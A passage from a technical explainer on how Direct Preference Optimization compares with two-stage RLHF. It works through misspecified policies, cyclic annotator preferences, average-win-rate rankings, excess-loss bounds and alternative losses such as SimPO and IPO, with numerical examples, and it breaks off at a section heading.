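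Reinforcement learning doesn't reliably find the exact solution. Rafailov and colleagues tested this on a task where they knew the true reward. They trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews with positive sentiment, and used a classifier to label the preference pairs and score the results. Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO obtained more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence. It also outperformed a version of PPO that received the classifier's scores directly. That version had no learned reward model, so its shortfall came from the optimisation. A better optimiser would bring PPO closer to the optimum it shares with DPO. That optimum still comes from a single reward function, even if preferences cycle.

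The data may not determine a best fit either. Preference datasets often contain just one label per pair. Taken alone, that label is most probable when the reward gap is infinite, so training keeps widening the gap in both a reward model and a DPO policy until something else stops it. (IPO, a related method, was partly motivated by concern about this kind of overfitting.) Where the widening stops depends on the network, the learning rate and the length of training, which can differ between the two methods. These factors affect the size of the gaps, but each response still has a single score, and each gap is still the difference between two scores.

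Comparisons also provide no direct information about responses that nobody compared. Suppose the reference policy gives y1 and y2 a probability of 20% each and spreads the other 60% over responses not in the data. A policy that gives y1 4%, y2 1% and the rest 95% has an implicit reward gap of log(0.04/0.20) − log(0.01/0.20) = log 4. If 80% of annotators prefer y1 to y2, this policy matches that rate exactly, even though it produces y1 far less often than the reference policy does. Lambert describes the same pattern in DPO training of a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model, where the probability of chosen responses can fall while the gap widens.

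In theory, RLHF has the same freedom, since a reward function can fit the comparisons perfectly and still give responses outside the data a very high score. In practice, PPO samples new responses during training and the reward network scores them, so the resulting policy depends on those scores. DPO doesn't sample new responses. Raheja and Pochhi report a theorem that captures part of this difference by showing that, to be sure of reaching the best policy, DPO needs data covering the responses of every policy it might consider, while online reinforcement learning needs to cover only those of the best one. If a population's preferences are cyclic, wider coverage would make the data more likely to include comparisons that no reward function can fit, but neither method could represent the cycle.

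### Policies that cannot express every reward

A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it can't produce every probability distribution over them. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) examines how this limit affects DPO, assuming that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the data are unlimited.

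Under these assumptions, they prove that DPO finds the implicit reward, among those the model can express, whose predicted preference probabilities are closest to the true ones in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often annotators compared it. The weights make no difference if the model can express the true reward, but otherwise the policy depends on which pairs the developers collected.

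Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has only one parameter, θ, and produces the responses with probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1, so it can't make A more likely without making B less likely. The reference policy has θ = 0 and produces each response a third of the time.

B is the best response, so θ should be negative. But if nearly all comparisons are between A and C, DPO mostly fits the fact that A beats C, which requires a positive θ. Solving the example at β = 10 gives these results:

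| Policy | A | B | C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 2.00 |
| RLHF with an accurate reward model | 31.6% | 35.1% | 33.3% | 2.02 |
| DPO, equal numbers of all three pairs | 31.9% | 34.8% | 33.3% | 2.01 |
| DPO, 98% A–C pairs and 1% of each other pair | 36.4% | 30.4% | 33.2% | 1.97 |

The differences are small because a β of 10 keeps every policy close to the reference. Still, in the last row DPO has made the best response less likely and lowered the average reward, even with unlimited and perfectly accurate data. RLHF can't lower the average reward below the reference's here. The reference is one of the available policies and has no KL penalty, so any policy that beats it on the full objective must have at least as high an average reward.

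RLHF gets a better result because it fits the comparisons and deals with the policy's limits in separate steps. Its reward model learns all three rewards. RLHF then optimizes the restricted policy against those rewards, weighting each response by how often the policy produces it. DPO does both at once, so its compromise between them depends on the number of comparisons per pair.

This advantage exists only if the reward model can express more than the policy can. If the reward model could express only the policy's implicit rewards, its best fit would be the one that DPO finds. The second stage would then return the DPO policy, since that policy is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward.

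Gopalan and colleagues propose a modified loss, AuxDPO, that gives DPO some of the freedom it lacks. During training, it adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response in the data, so the policy parameters no longer have to account for the entire reward. A penalty steers these numbers towards changes in reward that would not change the RLHF policy.

Before preference training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 25.4% on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. After training on UltraFeedback, it scored 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. When the training questions came from MMLU-Pro itself, it scored 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. The main comparisons don't include a model trained with two-stage RLHF, so they show that AuxDPO can improve on DPO, but not how much of the improvement comes from closing a gap with RLHF.

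Restricting the policy can't help with cycles, because it only removes some of the available rewards. AuxDPO adds rewards back, but its theory still gives each response one total score. (The practical version gives every record its own pair of adjustments. If the same response appeared in several records, the adjustments could absorb part of a cycle, but the finished policy doesn't include them.)

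According to the analysis, DPO cannot express the true preference probabilities when preferences are cyclic or the policy is restricted, so the result depends on how often annotators compared each pair. Cyclic preferences cause this problem even if the policy is unrestricted, and they cause it for a Bradley–Terry reward model as well.

### The claim that the equivalence is conditional

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) disputes that the two methods are always equivalent. According to its main theorem, they optimise the same objective only if the best RLHF policy makes every chosen response more likely than the rejected one. This condition can fail when the reference policy strongly favours the rejected response and the KL penalty keeps the trained policy close to it.

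The two-response case from the start of the derivation does not meet their condition. Annotators prefer y1 by 80% to 20%, but the best RLHF policy produces it only 30.8% of the time because the reference policy produced it only 10% of the time. Yang and colleagues argue that in such a case DPO would keep raising the probability of y1 and so end up with a different policy from RLHF.

The change-of-variables argument leads to a different answer. The table shows the DPO loss at the RLHF optimum and at a policy that makes y1 more likely.

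| Probability of y1 | Loss when the label favours y1 | Loss when the label favours y2 | Average over all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30.8% | 0.223 | 1.609 | 0.500 |
| 50% | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.545 |

The average loss is lower at the RLHF optimum, so minimizing the loss doesn't move DPO beyond it. The proof by Yang and colleagues reaches the opposite conclusion because it counts y1 as the winner every time annotators compare the pair. On those labels alone, the loss falls as y1 becomes more likely. But the same step would also work for pairs that satisfy their condition, so the proof doesn't show that the condition matters.

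If annotators chose y1 every time, DPO would widen the gap without limit. An explicit reward model trained on those labels would do the same, and so would RLHF using that model. The methods differ only if RLHF receives a finite true reward from somewhere other than the labels. According to an appendix in the paper itself, the substitution behind the DPO loss is also valid whether or not the best policy favours the chosen response. The paper's theorem therefore doesn't overturn the equivalence.

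The paper points out that DPO trains a policy to favour a response more than the reference policy did, which does not necessarily make that response the more likely one. Yang and colleagues estimate that 45.5% of pairs in one dataset fail their condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1.

That figure mostly reflects the reference policy. The log ratio of its probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses has a standard deviation of 46.69, while the correction due to reward averages only 0.20. Long responses tend to have much lower probabilities than short ones, so length probably accounts for much of the spread. The correction also looks too small. At β = 0.1, it implies an average reward gap of 0.02, which under Bradley–Terry would mean annotators were divided 50.5% to 49.5%. The reward scores were probably not on the Bradley–Terry scale, and scaling them up would lower the failure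 rate.

The same point applies to tests of ranking accuracy, which count how often a trained model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. A model can score low on such a test even if DPO learned the preference. The policy in the two-response case would fail it, although its implicit reward predicts the annotators' choices exactly. A test of what DPO learned has to divide each response's probability by its probability under the reference model before comparing them.

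Yang and colleagues add a margin to the DPO loss to make chosen responses more likely in absolute terms, and call the result CPO. Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with CPO won 32.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user prompts, compared with 28.9% when trained with DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, the win rates after correcting for response length were 26.6% for CPO and 25.1% for DPO.

The gap was larger when they deliberately worsened the reference policy by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20% of the data. CPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was then 27.6%, compared with 17.2% for DPO. These two figures come from a newer judge, so they are not comparable with the previous pair. CPO's advantage seems useful, especially when the reference policy is poor. But the experiments compare CPO with DPO and its variants, not with RLHF, so they don't test the claim about equivalence.

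CPO aims to make every chosen response more likely than the rejected one, which is impossible when preferences are cyclic. If the data contain y1 chosen over y2, y2 over y3 and y3 over y1, no policy can satisfy all three preferences, because probabilities, like rewards, put the responses in a single order. CPO's guarantee that a large enough margin achieves this goal for every pair relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption.

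### Generalising to unfamiliar responses

DPO's implicit reward model and an explicit reward model can agree on every comparison in the training data and still disagree about new responses. According to Yang and colleagues, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found that the implicit model generalises significantly worse when the data change. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) likewise describes weaker generalisation as the trade-off for DPO's simpler training.

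In an early experiment by Rafailov and colleagues, however, DPO did better than PPO on an unfamiliar kind of text. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, then tested them on news articles. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's did so 26% of the time when both models always picked the most probable next token. With slightly more random sampling, the figures were 31% and 23%. DPO did better even though PPO also trained on additional Reddit prompts without preference labels.

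These findings can both be right because one concerns how accurately an implicit reward ranks unfamiliar pairs, while the other concerns the quality of the text a policy writes, which GPT-4 judged in the news experiment. The quality of PPO's text depends on how well reinforcement learning worked as well as on the reward model, so PPO could do worse than DPO even with a good reward model.

Results from Gopalan and colleagues suggest that generalisation also varies by model. After DPO training on UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the unfamiliar pairs of RewardBench 2 rose by 14% relative to the starting model, while that of the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B fell by 8%. With AuxDPO, their accuracy rose by 32% and 18%, respectively. A pair counted as correct if the model's own probabilities scored the chosen response above the rejected one, without dividing by the reference model's probabilities,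 so these results are only indirect evidence about the implicit reward.

An explicit reward model could plausibly generalise better than a DPO policy because it only has to score a finished response, while the policy has to encode its score in the probability of every token and still be able to write. For some tasks, such as mathematical proofs, checking a response is much easier than writing one. A reward model might then learn a simple rule from limited data, and reinforcement learning could use new samples to find responses that satisfy that rule.

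This would be an advantage when learning from finite data, which the comparison of ideal solutions leaves out. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) concerns the value of reinforcement learning in fine-tuning. Gopalan and colleagues cite it among the papers that question the assumption that the policy in two-stage RLHF is unrestricted.

Better generalisation would make the scores for new responses more accurate where a correct score exists. In a cycle, no set of scores is correct for every pair, so even a reward model that generalises perfectly must still get at least one pair wrong. Because RLHF has a separate first stage, developers can replace the reward network with one that compares pairs, like Mistral's, and then train the policy on win rates. Standard DPO doesn't allow this, because its score for each response is built into the policy.

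## What DPO learns from cyclic preferences

DPO converges to a definite policy even when no reward function fits the preferences. The calculations below assume unlimited data, three possible responses, and a policy that can assign them any probabilities.

For a single pair, training pushes the gap in implicit reward with strength P − σ(gap). A response in several pairs gets a push from each, weighted by how often annotators compared that pair. Training settles where the pushes on each response sum to zero. The average loss is a convex function of the reward gaps, so only one set of gaps meets this condition.

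### The symmetric cycle

In the symmetric cycle, annotators prefer y1 to y2, y2 to y3 and y3 to y1, each two-thirds of the time. Suppose they compare the three pairs equally often.

If all three implicit rewards are equal, DPO predicts 50% for every pair. Comparisons with y2 then push the reward of y1 up with strength 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6, and comparisons with y3 push it down equally hard. These pushes cancel, as do those on y2 and y3, so equal rewards are the solution.

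Equal implicit rewards mean that the policy is identical to the reference policy. Training starts from the reference policy, so on average the policy doesn't change and the loss stays at log 2, or 0.693. A model that could predict 2/3 for each pair would reach a loss of 0.637.

This outcome is only as balanced as the reference policy. If the reference produces y1 80% of the time and the other two 10% each, the DPO policy does too, and a policy that always gives y3 beats it in 62% of comparisons.

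Sampling error also easily breaks the exact tie. With 100 labels for each pair, the recorded shares would differ from 2/3 by a few points. At β = 0.1, a typical chance difference (one standard deviation) makes one response four or five times as likely as another, relative to the reference model.

### The three-response example

In the three-response example, the majorities are 80% for y1 over y2, 55% for y2 over y3 and 60% for y3 over y1. If annotators again compare the pairs equally often, the pushes cancel when

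σ(r1 − r2) + σ(r1 − r3) = 0.80 + 0.40 = 1.20

σ(r2 − r1) + σ(r2 − r3) = 0.20 + 0.55 = 0.75

σ(r3 − r1) + σ(r3 − r2) = 0.60 + 0.45 = 1.05

Only the differences between r1, r2 and r3 matter, so we can set r2 to zero. This gives r1 = 0.615 and r3 = 0.410. In the first equation, σ(0.615) is 0.649 and σ(0.205) is 0.551, which add up to 1.20. The other two equations also hold.

| Preference | Share of annotators | DPO's prediction |
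|---|---|---|
| y1 over y2 | 80% | 65% |
| y2 over y3 | 55% | 40% |
| y3 over y1 | 60% | 45% |

DPO reverses two of the three majorities, and each of its predictions is 15 percentage points too low. The three errors are equal because the equations make the errors for each response cancel. If DPO underestimates how often y1 beats y2, it must overestimate by the same amount how often y1 beats y3, which means it underestimates how often y3 beats y1. The same reasoning applies to y2 and y3. In the symmetric cycle, each error is 1/6.

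The implicit rewards don't depend on β, but the trained policy does. If the reference policy gives each response equal probability, the trained policy is proportional to exp(r/β). At β = 1, it gives y1 a probability of 42%, y3 35% and y2 23%. At β = 0.1, these probabilities are 88.4%, 11.4% and 0.2%.

This second policy beats the reference in 56% of comparisons. A policy that always gives y3 beats it in 59%, though DPO has made y3 less likely than it was at the start. (A Nash policy, by definition, would not lose to y3 more than half the time.)

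### The closest Bradley–Terry model

The loss on any pair has an unavoidable part, which comes from disagreement among annotators, and a part that comes from wrong predictions. If the true probability is P and the model predicts Q, the second part is

P log(P/Q) + (1 − P) log[(1 − P)/(1 − Q)]

The loss from wrong predictions is the KL divergence between the true and predicted preference probabilities. In the symmetric cycle, the total loss is 0.6931, with 0.6365 from disagreement and 0.0566 from wrong predictions. In the three-response example, the total is 0.6695, with 0.6205 from disagreement and 0.0490 from wrong predictions. The reference policy's loss in that example is also 0.6931, and no model of these preferences could reach a loss below 0.6205, so DPO closes about a third of the gap.

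Pukdee and colleagues prove that this split holds for Bradley–Terry training in general, with each pair weighted by how often annotators compared it. Training can only reduce the second part, so with unlimited data it finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the annotators' preferences in weighted KL divergence, even when those preferences are cyclic. Statisticians call this model a projection. The theorem concerns explicit rewards, but DPO has the same best fit.

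They also tested the effect of more data by training small networks on two sets of synthetic comparisons. One set came from a Bradley–Terry model, and the other from an altered version that has the same best-fitting reward but that no reward fits exactly. Increasing the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072 cut the error in the learned reward from roughly 0.25 to 0.10 on the original preferences and 0.07 on the altered ones.

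The predicted probabilities improved less on the altered preferences. Their average error fell from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 6.9 to 2.8 on the original preferences. The networks were still improving at the largest sample size, so more data would remove some of the 6.6-point error.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* shows that when all the preferences are close to 50%, the projection approaches a weighted least-squares fit to the log-odds. With even sampling, this fit gives the split into a ranking and a cycle that Jiang and colleagues use. In the three-response example, the least-squares gaps were 0.72 between y1 and y2 and 0.46 between y3 and y2. DPO ranks the responses in the same order, with somewhat smaller gaps of 0.61 and 0.41.

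### Ordering by average win rate

Each equation for the three-response example sets the predicted wins of one response equal to its actual wins. Dividing these wins by two, the number of opponents each response has, gives average win rates of 60% for y1, 52.5% for y3 and 37.5% for y2. DPO matches all three averages even though its prediction for every pair is wrong.

It also ranks the responses by these averages, however many responses there are. Suppose developers draw both responses in each pair independently from a comparison distribution μ. At the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate against μ equals its true one. If y has a higher reward than y', the model predicts that y does better than y' against every possible opponent, so y also has the higher predicted average. Since the predicted averages equal the true ones, the rewards rank the responses by their true average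 win rates.

Voting theorists call this average a Borda score. Giving a response two points for each first place and one for each second place ranks the responses in the same order. The 20 annotators in the three-response example would give y1 24 points, y3 21 and y2 15. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) credits the link between Borda scores and Bradley–Terry training to *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2024).

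Choosing the response with the highest average win rate can conflict with majority preferences even when there is no Condorcet cycle, though a high average is still a sensible reason to choose a response. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* gives an example with three responses, A, B and C. At one of the preference strengths it considers, 60% of annotators prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C. The majorities agree on the order A, B, C, so A is the Condorcet winner, but B has the highest average win rate, at 64% compared with 60% for A.

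B still has the highest average win rate, 64% against 60% for A, because it beats C by so much. With even sampling, a uniform reference and β = 0.1, the DPO policy would produce B about three-quarters of the time and A most of the rest. The majority preference for A over B is as clear as the one between A and C, but DPO reverses it because B does better than A against C.

### How sampling picks the winner

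An average win rate depends on the opponents, and developers choose those when they build the dataset. In the symmetric cycle, suppose that annotators compare y1 with y2 twice as often as they compare each of the other pairs. The condition for y1 becomes

2σ(r1 − r2) + σ(r1 − r3) = 2 × 2/3 + 1/3 = 5/3

For y3, the condition is σ(r3 − r1) + σ(r3 − r2) = 1, which puts r3 halfway between r1 and r2. If g is half the gap between r1 and r2, then 2σ(2g) + σ(g) = 5/3, and g is about 0.134. DPO now ranks the responses y1, y3, y2 from highest to lowest. At β = 0.1 and with a uniform reference, the policy gives them probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5%.

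No annotator's opinion has changed. Developers would get the same pair frequencies by drawing responses independently, with probabilities of 40% for y1, 40% for y2 and 20% for y3. Against responses drawn from that distribution, y1 wins 53% of the time, y3 50% and y2 47%. By symmetry, doubling the y2–y3 comparisons instead would put y2 first, and doubling the y3–y1 comparisons would put y3 first.

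The three-response example isn't symmetric, but sampling can change its winner too. These are the policies with a uniform reference and β = 0.1:

| How often annotators compare each pair | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three pairs equally often | 88.4% | 0.2% | 11.4% |
| y3 with y1 twice as often as the other pairs | 39.9% | 0.3% | 59.8% |
| y1 with y2 never | 0.2% | 88.0% | 11.8% |

y3 overtakes y1 once annotators compare those two more than 1.75 times as often as they compare each of the other pairs. In the last row, y1 and y2 trade places almost exactly. Without the comparison between them, the data contain no loop, so a reward fits the other two preferences perfectly. The loss is as low as it can go, and nobody could tell from the training results that 80% of annotators prefer y1 to y2, the response that the policy nearly always gives.

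Gaps like this are common because preference datasets often contain only one pair per prompt. The policy's ranking of the other responses then has to come from training on similar prompts, so it can depend on which responses were compared for those prompts.

The starting model can also affect which response wins. If it generates the responses that annotators compare, it determines μ. Suppose it produces y1 half the time and y2 and y3 a quarter of the time each. In the symmetric cycle, y3 then has the highest average win rate, 54%, because it beats the response that annotators see most often. A different starting model could change DPO's ranking, even with the same annotators.

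### How much loss a cycle causes

Wills and colleagues prove limits on how well DPO can fit preferences with nonzero cycle sums. They measure fit by excess loss, the difference between DPO's average loss and the lowest loss that any model of the preferences could reach. They assume that both responses in a pair come independently from the same distribution, and that the average squared log-odds is finite, which rules out unanimous preferences.

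Let I be the average squared cycle sum of three responses drawn from that distribution. If the choice of reward is unrestricted, the best reward has an excess loss of at most I/24. If all the true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ for some positive δ, the excess loss is at least δ²I/6, whatever reward DPO learns.

The proof starts from the cyclic part of the log-odds, whose average square is I/3. The loss has curvature of at most 1/4, so an error of size x in the log-odds adds at most x²/8 to the loss. Taking the cyclic part as the error gives an upper limit of I/24 on the average added loss. The bounds on the probabilities keep the curvature above δ², which gives the lower limit.

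The symmetric cycle is a simple test case. Because independent draws can repeat a response, two draws differ with probability 2/3, and three draws all differ with probability 2/9. The squared cycle sum is 4.32 when all three differ and zero otherwise, so I is 0.961. The actual excess loss is 2/3 of 0.0566, or about 0.0377.

| | Lower limit | Actual excess loss | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric cycle | 0.018 | 0.038 | 0.040 |
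| Three-response example | 0.006 | 0.033 | 0.037 |

The upper limit is close in both cases. The lower limit is looser, partly because the proof replaces δ(1 − δ) with the smaller δ². Without that step, the lower limit would be 0.036 for the symmetric cycle. It is especially loose in the three-response example because the 80% preference restricts δ to at most 0.2.

A larger network doesn't remove this loss. Wills and colleagues separate the excess loss of networks with ReLU activations, a standard type, into an error from limited network size, an error from limited data, and the term that depends on I. More parameters reduce the first, and more data reduce the second. The lower limit applies at every network size, provided the scores stay within a fixed range and no preference is too close to unanimous.

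Excess loss also limits how far accuracy can fall below its best possible value. Accuracy here means how often the policy has shifted probability, relative to the reference, towards the response that an annotator prefers. The shortfall is at most the square root of twice the excess loss. In the three-response example, leaving out repeated responses, this limit is 31 percentage points. The actual shortfall is 10 points, because DPO agrees with 55% of annotators' choices and a model that followed the majority on each pair would agree with 65%.

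Ranking the responses y3, y1, y2 would agree with 62%. Some of DPO's shortfall therefore comes from the logistic loss rather than from giving each response a single score. The loss favours accurate average probabilities over getting the most majorities right.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* derives the same formula for the loss from cycles when preferences are close to even: one-eighth of the average squared cyclic part. It then compares the formula with 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two language models. The best set of scores lost 0.0034 bits per comparison, and the formula predicted 0.0038.

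The loss for the symmetric cycle is 0.082 bits per comparison, 24 times the Arena loss. Sampling noise accounts for part of the Arena loss, and removing it leaves roughly 0.0013 bits. But the Arena votes rank whole models over many prompts, so cycles among responses to a single prompt could be much stronger.

### Cycles and the features a model can use

Dong and colleagues ask how excess loss depends on the features a model can use to distinguish responses. Reward models usually turn a response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compute the score from that list. Two responses with the same embedding must therefore get the same score.

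The excess loss is exactly the sum of two average KL divergences, the representation loss and the agreement cost. The representation loss measures how much preference information disappears when the embedding merges different responses. The agreement cost measures how far the remaining preferences are from anything the reward predicts.

Their example is the symmetric cycle, with two binary features for each response: (1,0) for y1, (0,1) for y2 and (1,1) for y3. A model that can use only the first feature can't tell y1 from y3. On average, the two beat y2 half the time, so the merged preferences contain no cycle and equal rewards fit them perfectly. All of the excess loss of 0.038 is then representation loss. With both features, the model can distinguish all three responses, and the full 0.038 becomes agreement cost.

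Dong and colleagues prove that the excess loss is at least

2e + (ℓ²/2) × C, where ℓ = log[(1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ)]

Here e is the average squared difference between the true preferences and the merged ones. C is the probability that three random responses form a Condorcet cycle in which every majority is at least 50% plus δ, with less weight on cycles that contain a lopsided pair. As an embedding becomes more detailed, e can only fall, while a lower limit on C rises, so the paper concludes that a richer representation involves a trade-off.

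For the symmetric cycle with both features, Dong and colleagues' bound gives 0.012, which is correct but weaker than the 0.018 from Wills and colleagues. Dong and colleagues' bound also applies only to rewards that never predict a more lopsided preference than the merged data show. The best fit for the three-response example violates this condition, which Dong and colleagues call mild. DPO predicts a 60–40 split between y3 and y2, but annotators split only 55–45.

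An appendix extends the result to DPO, whose implicit reward is a sum over the tokens in a response. The split into two parts still holds, but the lower bound on the excess loss uses 8e instead of 2e, which can't be right. If the features don't distinguish the responses in the symmetric cycle at all, the excess loss is only 0.038, while 8e is 0.148. The original 2e is 0.037, which is below the excess loss, as a lower bound must be.

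#### Experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers

Dong and colleagues tested the trade-off on synthetic preferences and three real datasets. The synthetic annotators belong to several types, whose tastes combine a shared ranking, a cyclic component that varies by type, and noise. The real datasets are Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi), and MT-Bench (human judgments of chatbot answers in multi-turn conversations). They converted the ratings and rankings into pairwise preferences.

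For the real datasets, Dong and colleagues took embeddings from two pretrained text encoders, MiniLM and MPNet. At each embedding size, they grouped the items that the embedding couldn't distinguish and fitted one Bradley–Terry score per group. For DPO, they computed implicit rewards from a fixed policy and a fixed reference, then averaged the rewards within each group. The experiment shows how the two-part split applies to an existing policy rather than what DPO learns, because they didn't train a DPO policy.

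The results appear as curves, without a table of values. Across the datasets, representation loss fell and agreement cost rose as the embedding grew. The total was often lowest at an intermediate size.

The theory predicts the first two trends, but the third needs another explanation. If a larger embedding keeps all the old distinctions and adds new ones, every earlier reward is still available, so the lowest achievable excess loss can fall or stay the same, as in the symmetric cycle, but it can't rise. Overfitting to a sample is unlikely to be the cause, since the losses for the real datasets come from the full data. The explicit scores may not have fully converged, and the implicit rewards came from a policy not fitted to these preferences. The experiments therefore support the split between the two kinds of loss more than they support the advice to keep embeddings small.

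#### Repeated training

Developers often repeat preference training, using new responses from the updated model. Dong and colleagues study a simplified version in which each round fits an embedding and a reward, then makes high-reward responses more common in the next round's data. This procedure guarantees neither a lower representation error nor fewer cycles. In a ten-round synthetic test, the total excess loss and the representation error rose, while the agreement cost rose for some embedding sizes and fell for others.

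They also prove that the process can stop changing only when all the responses still in the data have equal rewards. They describe this as a failure because the reward no longer ranks anything, but it can also happen after successful training, if only the best response is left. The evenly sampled symmetric cycle meets the condition from the start. Its best-fitting rewards are equal, so the data and rewards stay the same in every later round, even though two-thirds of annotators still prefer one response in each pair.

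## Other losses that need no reward model

Many other losses train a policy on preference data without a reward network. They differ in the shape of the loss, whether they use a reference policy, and whether they need pairs. Regardless of these choices, any loss that can be computed using only one score per response, s(y), has the same limit as DPO on cyclic preferences, because the differences between scores around three responses always sum to zero.

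### Scores without a reference policy

SLiC-HF, SimPO and ORPO drop the reference policy from the score. In the table, d is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score.

| Method | Score s(y) | Loss for one record |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] | −log σ(d) |
| SLiC-HF | log π(y) | max(0, δ − d), plus a fine-tuning term |
| SimPO | (β/length) × log π(y) | −log σ(d − γ) |
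| ORPO | log[π(y)/(1 − π(y))] | −log σ(d), plus a fine-tuning term |

SLiC-HF uses a hinge loss, which falls to zero once the chosen response leads the rejected one by a margin δ. The version in *3D-Properties* (2024) also raises the probability of the chosen response directly. SimPO divides the log-probability by the number of tokens, because responses would otherwise score lower for being longer. ORPO compares odds instead of probabilities and, as Raheja and Pochhi explain, merges supervised fine-tuning and preference training into one stage.

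The SimPO margin γ applies to a pair of responses rather than to a single response, but this doesn't let SimPO represent cyclic preferences. In a cycle, y1's score would have to exceed y2's by γ, y2's would have to exceed y3's by γ, and y3's would have to exceed y1's by γ. The three differences would then add up to 3γ, which is impossible because each score is added once and subtracted once, so the total is always zero.

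Dropping the reference changes the policy that training produces when preferences form a symmetric cycle. DPO and SimPO both end with equal scores, but in DPO this means the policy matches the reference, while in SimPO it means every response has the same average log-probability per token. Three responses of the same length therefore become equally likely under SimPO, but a 10-token response is far more likely than a 20-token one. If the average token probability is 0.8, their probabilities are about 10.7% and 1.2%, even though annotators favoured neither response overall.

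### Changing the loss curve

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) puts DPO, SLiC and IPO into one family. Each loss in the family keeps DPO's implicit reward, including the reference policy, and applies a different curve to the gap in that reward between the chosen and rejected responses. DPO uses the logistic curve, SLiC the hinge and IPO a square. The paper also lists three curves from the classification literature that nobody had yet used for preference training.

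They also extend the equivalence between DPO and RLHF to the whole family. For any of these curves, the policy that minimises the loss is the best KL-penalised policy for the reward function that minimises the same loss. The policy therefore still expresses a reward, but which reward depends on the curve.

Wills and colleagues point out that their cycle-sum criterion covers other methods based on score differences. For each pair of responses, the criterion uses the score gap that would minimise the loss on that pair alone. Scores can produce all these ideal gaps at once only if the gaps sum to zero around every cycle of three responses. If a share P of annotators prefer the first response in a pair, the ideal gap is the log-odds of P under the logistic loss and 2P − 1 under the squared loss. Under the hinge loss, it is 1 in favour of the majority's choice, however small the majority.

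The table shows the results for the three-response example, with a uniform reference, β = 0.1 and equal numbers of all three comparisons.

| Loss | Sum of ideal gaps | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 1.99 | 88.4% | 0.2% | 11.4% |
| Squared | 0.90 | 70.5% | 3.5% | 25.9% |
| Hinge | 3.00 | 50.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% |

None of the sums is zero, so no policy gives every pair its ideal gap. With the hinge loss, no policy can do so even when three responses have a clear order, unless some pair is tied or unanimous. Without such a pair, each ideal gap is 1 or −1, and three such numbers never add up to zero.

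In the symmetric cycle, the hinge loss doesn't single out a policy, because its average value is the same for all scores within 1 of each other. At β = 0.1, that includes policies that make one response 22,000 times as likely as another, relative to the reference. Training starts from the reference, where the average gradient is zero, but nothing pulls the policy back if sampling noise moves it.

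*Cal-DPO* (2024) suggests that SLiC and IPO have a potential advantage because they don't require the Bradley–Terry model and can work with general preference probabilities. This is true in that both losses are defined for any preferences, but DPO's loss is too. SLiC can also produce a tie between y1 and y3 when 60% of annotators prefer y3.

Tang and colleagues write that they "do not make any assumption on the preference structure", but add that maximising a reward implicitly assumes that the responses can be ranked. When responses can't be ranked, they recommend other solutions, such as a Nash equilibrium, and say that in general one should train a model that scores pairs. In their summarisation experiment, the different curves performed about equally well once β had been tuned for each, so the choice of curve may matter less in practice than the table suggests.

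#### Losses designed to get the ranking right

Mohri and Zhong (2026) prove in *Mind the Gap* that, for neural networks, a low value of the standard losses does not guarantee that the model ranks most pairs correctly. A network may be unable to give two near-identical responses very different scores. The loss for ranking them wrongly is then almost as low as the loss for ranking them correctly, so a model can have a low loss and still rank them wrongly. To fix this, they require a margin between the scores, and they interpret SLiC, SimPO and IPO as losses that already contain one.

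They tested three loss functions with a margin of 1 on human-labelled dialogues. Ranking accuracy was 71.6% for the logistic loss, 94.5% for the squared loss and 99.7% for a cubic version of the hinge. But each dialogue has only one pair of replies, so one score per reply can fit every label. The experiment therefore couldn't have revealed a problem with cycles.

Mohri and Zhong prove guarantees relative to the best scoring function available to the model. In the three-response example, a loss with a perfect guarantee would reach 62% agreement with annotators, the most any ranking can achieve, while following the majority on each pair would reach 65%. Mohri and Zhong acknowledge that no single score per response can capture cyclic preferences and that methods that handle them abandon reward modelling.

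### IPO and the average win rate

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, start from preference probabilities instead of rewards. Their objective, ΨPO, is to find the policy that maximises

(average of Ψ(P(y ≻ y')) for y drawn from π and y' drawn from μ) − τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here μ is the comparison distribution, τ plays the role of β, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. (Raheja and Pochhi use the name ΨPO for the family of loss curves that Tang and colleagues describe, which is not the same thing.)

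If Ψ turns a probability into log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the average for each response is its reward minus a constant, so the best policy is the same as for RLHF and DPO. When the model doesn't hold, the policies no longer match. With even sampling, averaging the log-odds then gives the least-squares rewards, and the gaps between these rewards differ somewhat from DPO's.

#### Why DPO overfits near-certain preferences

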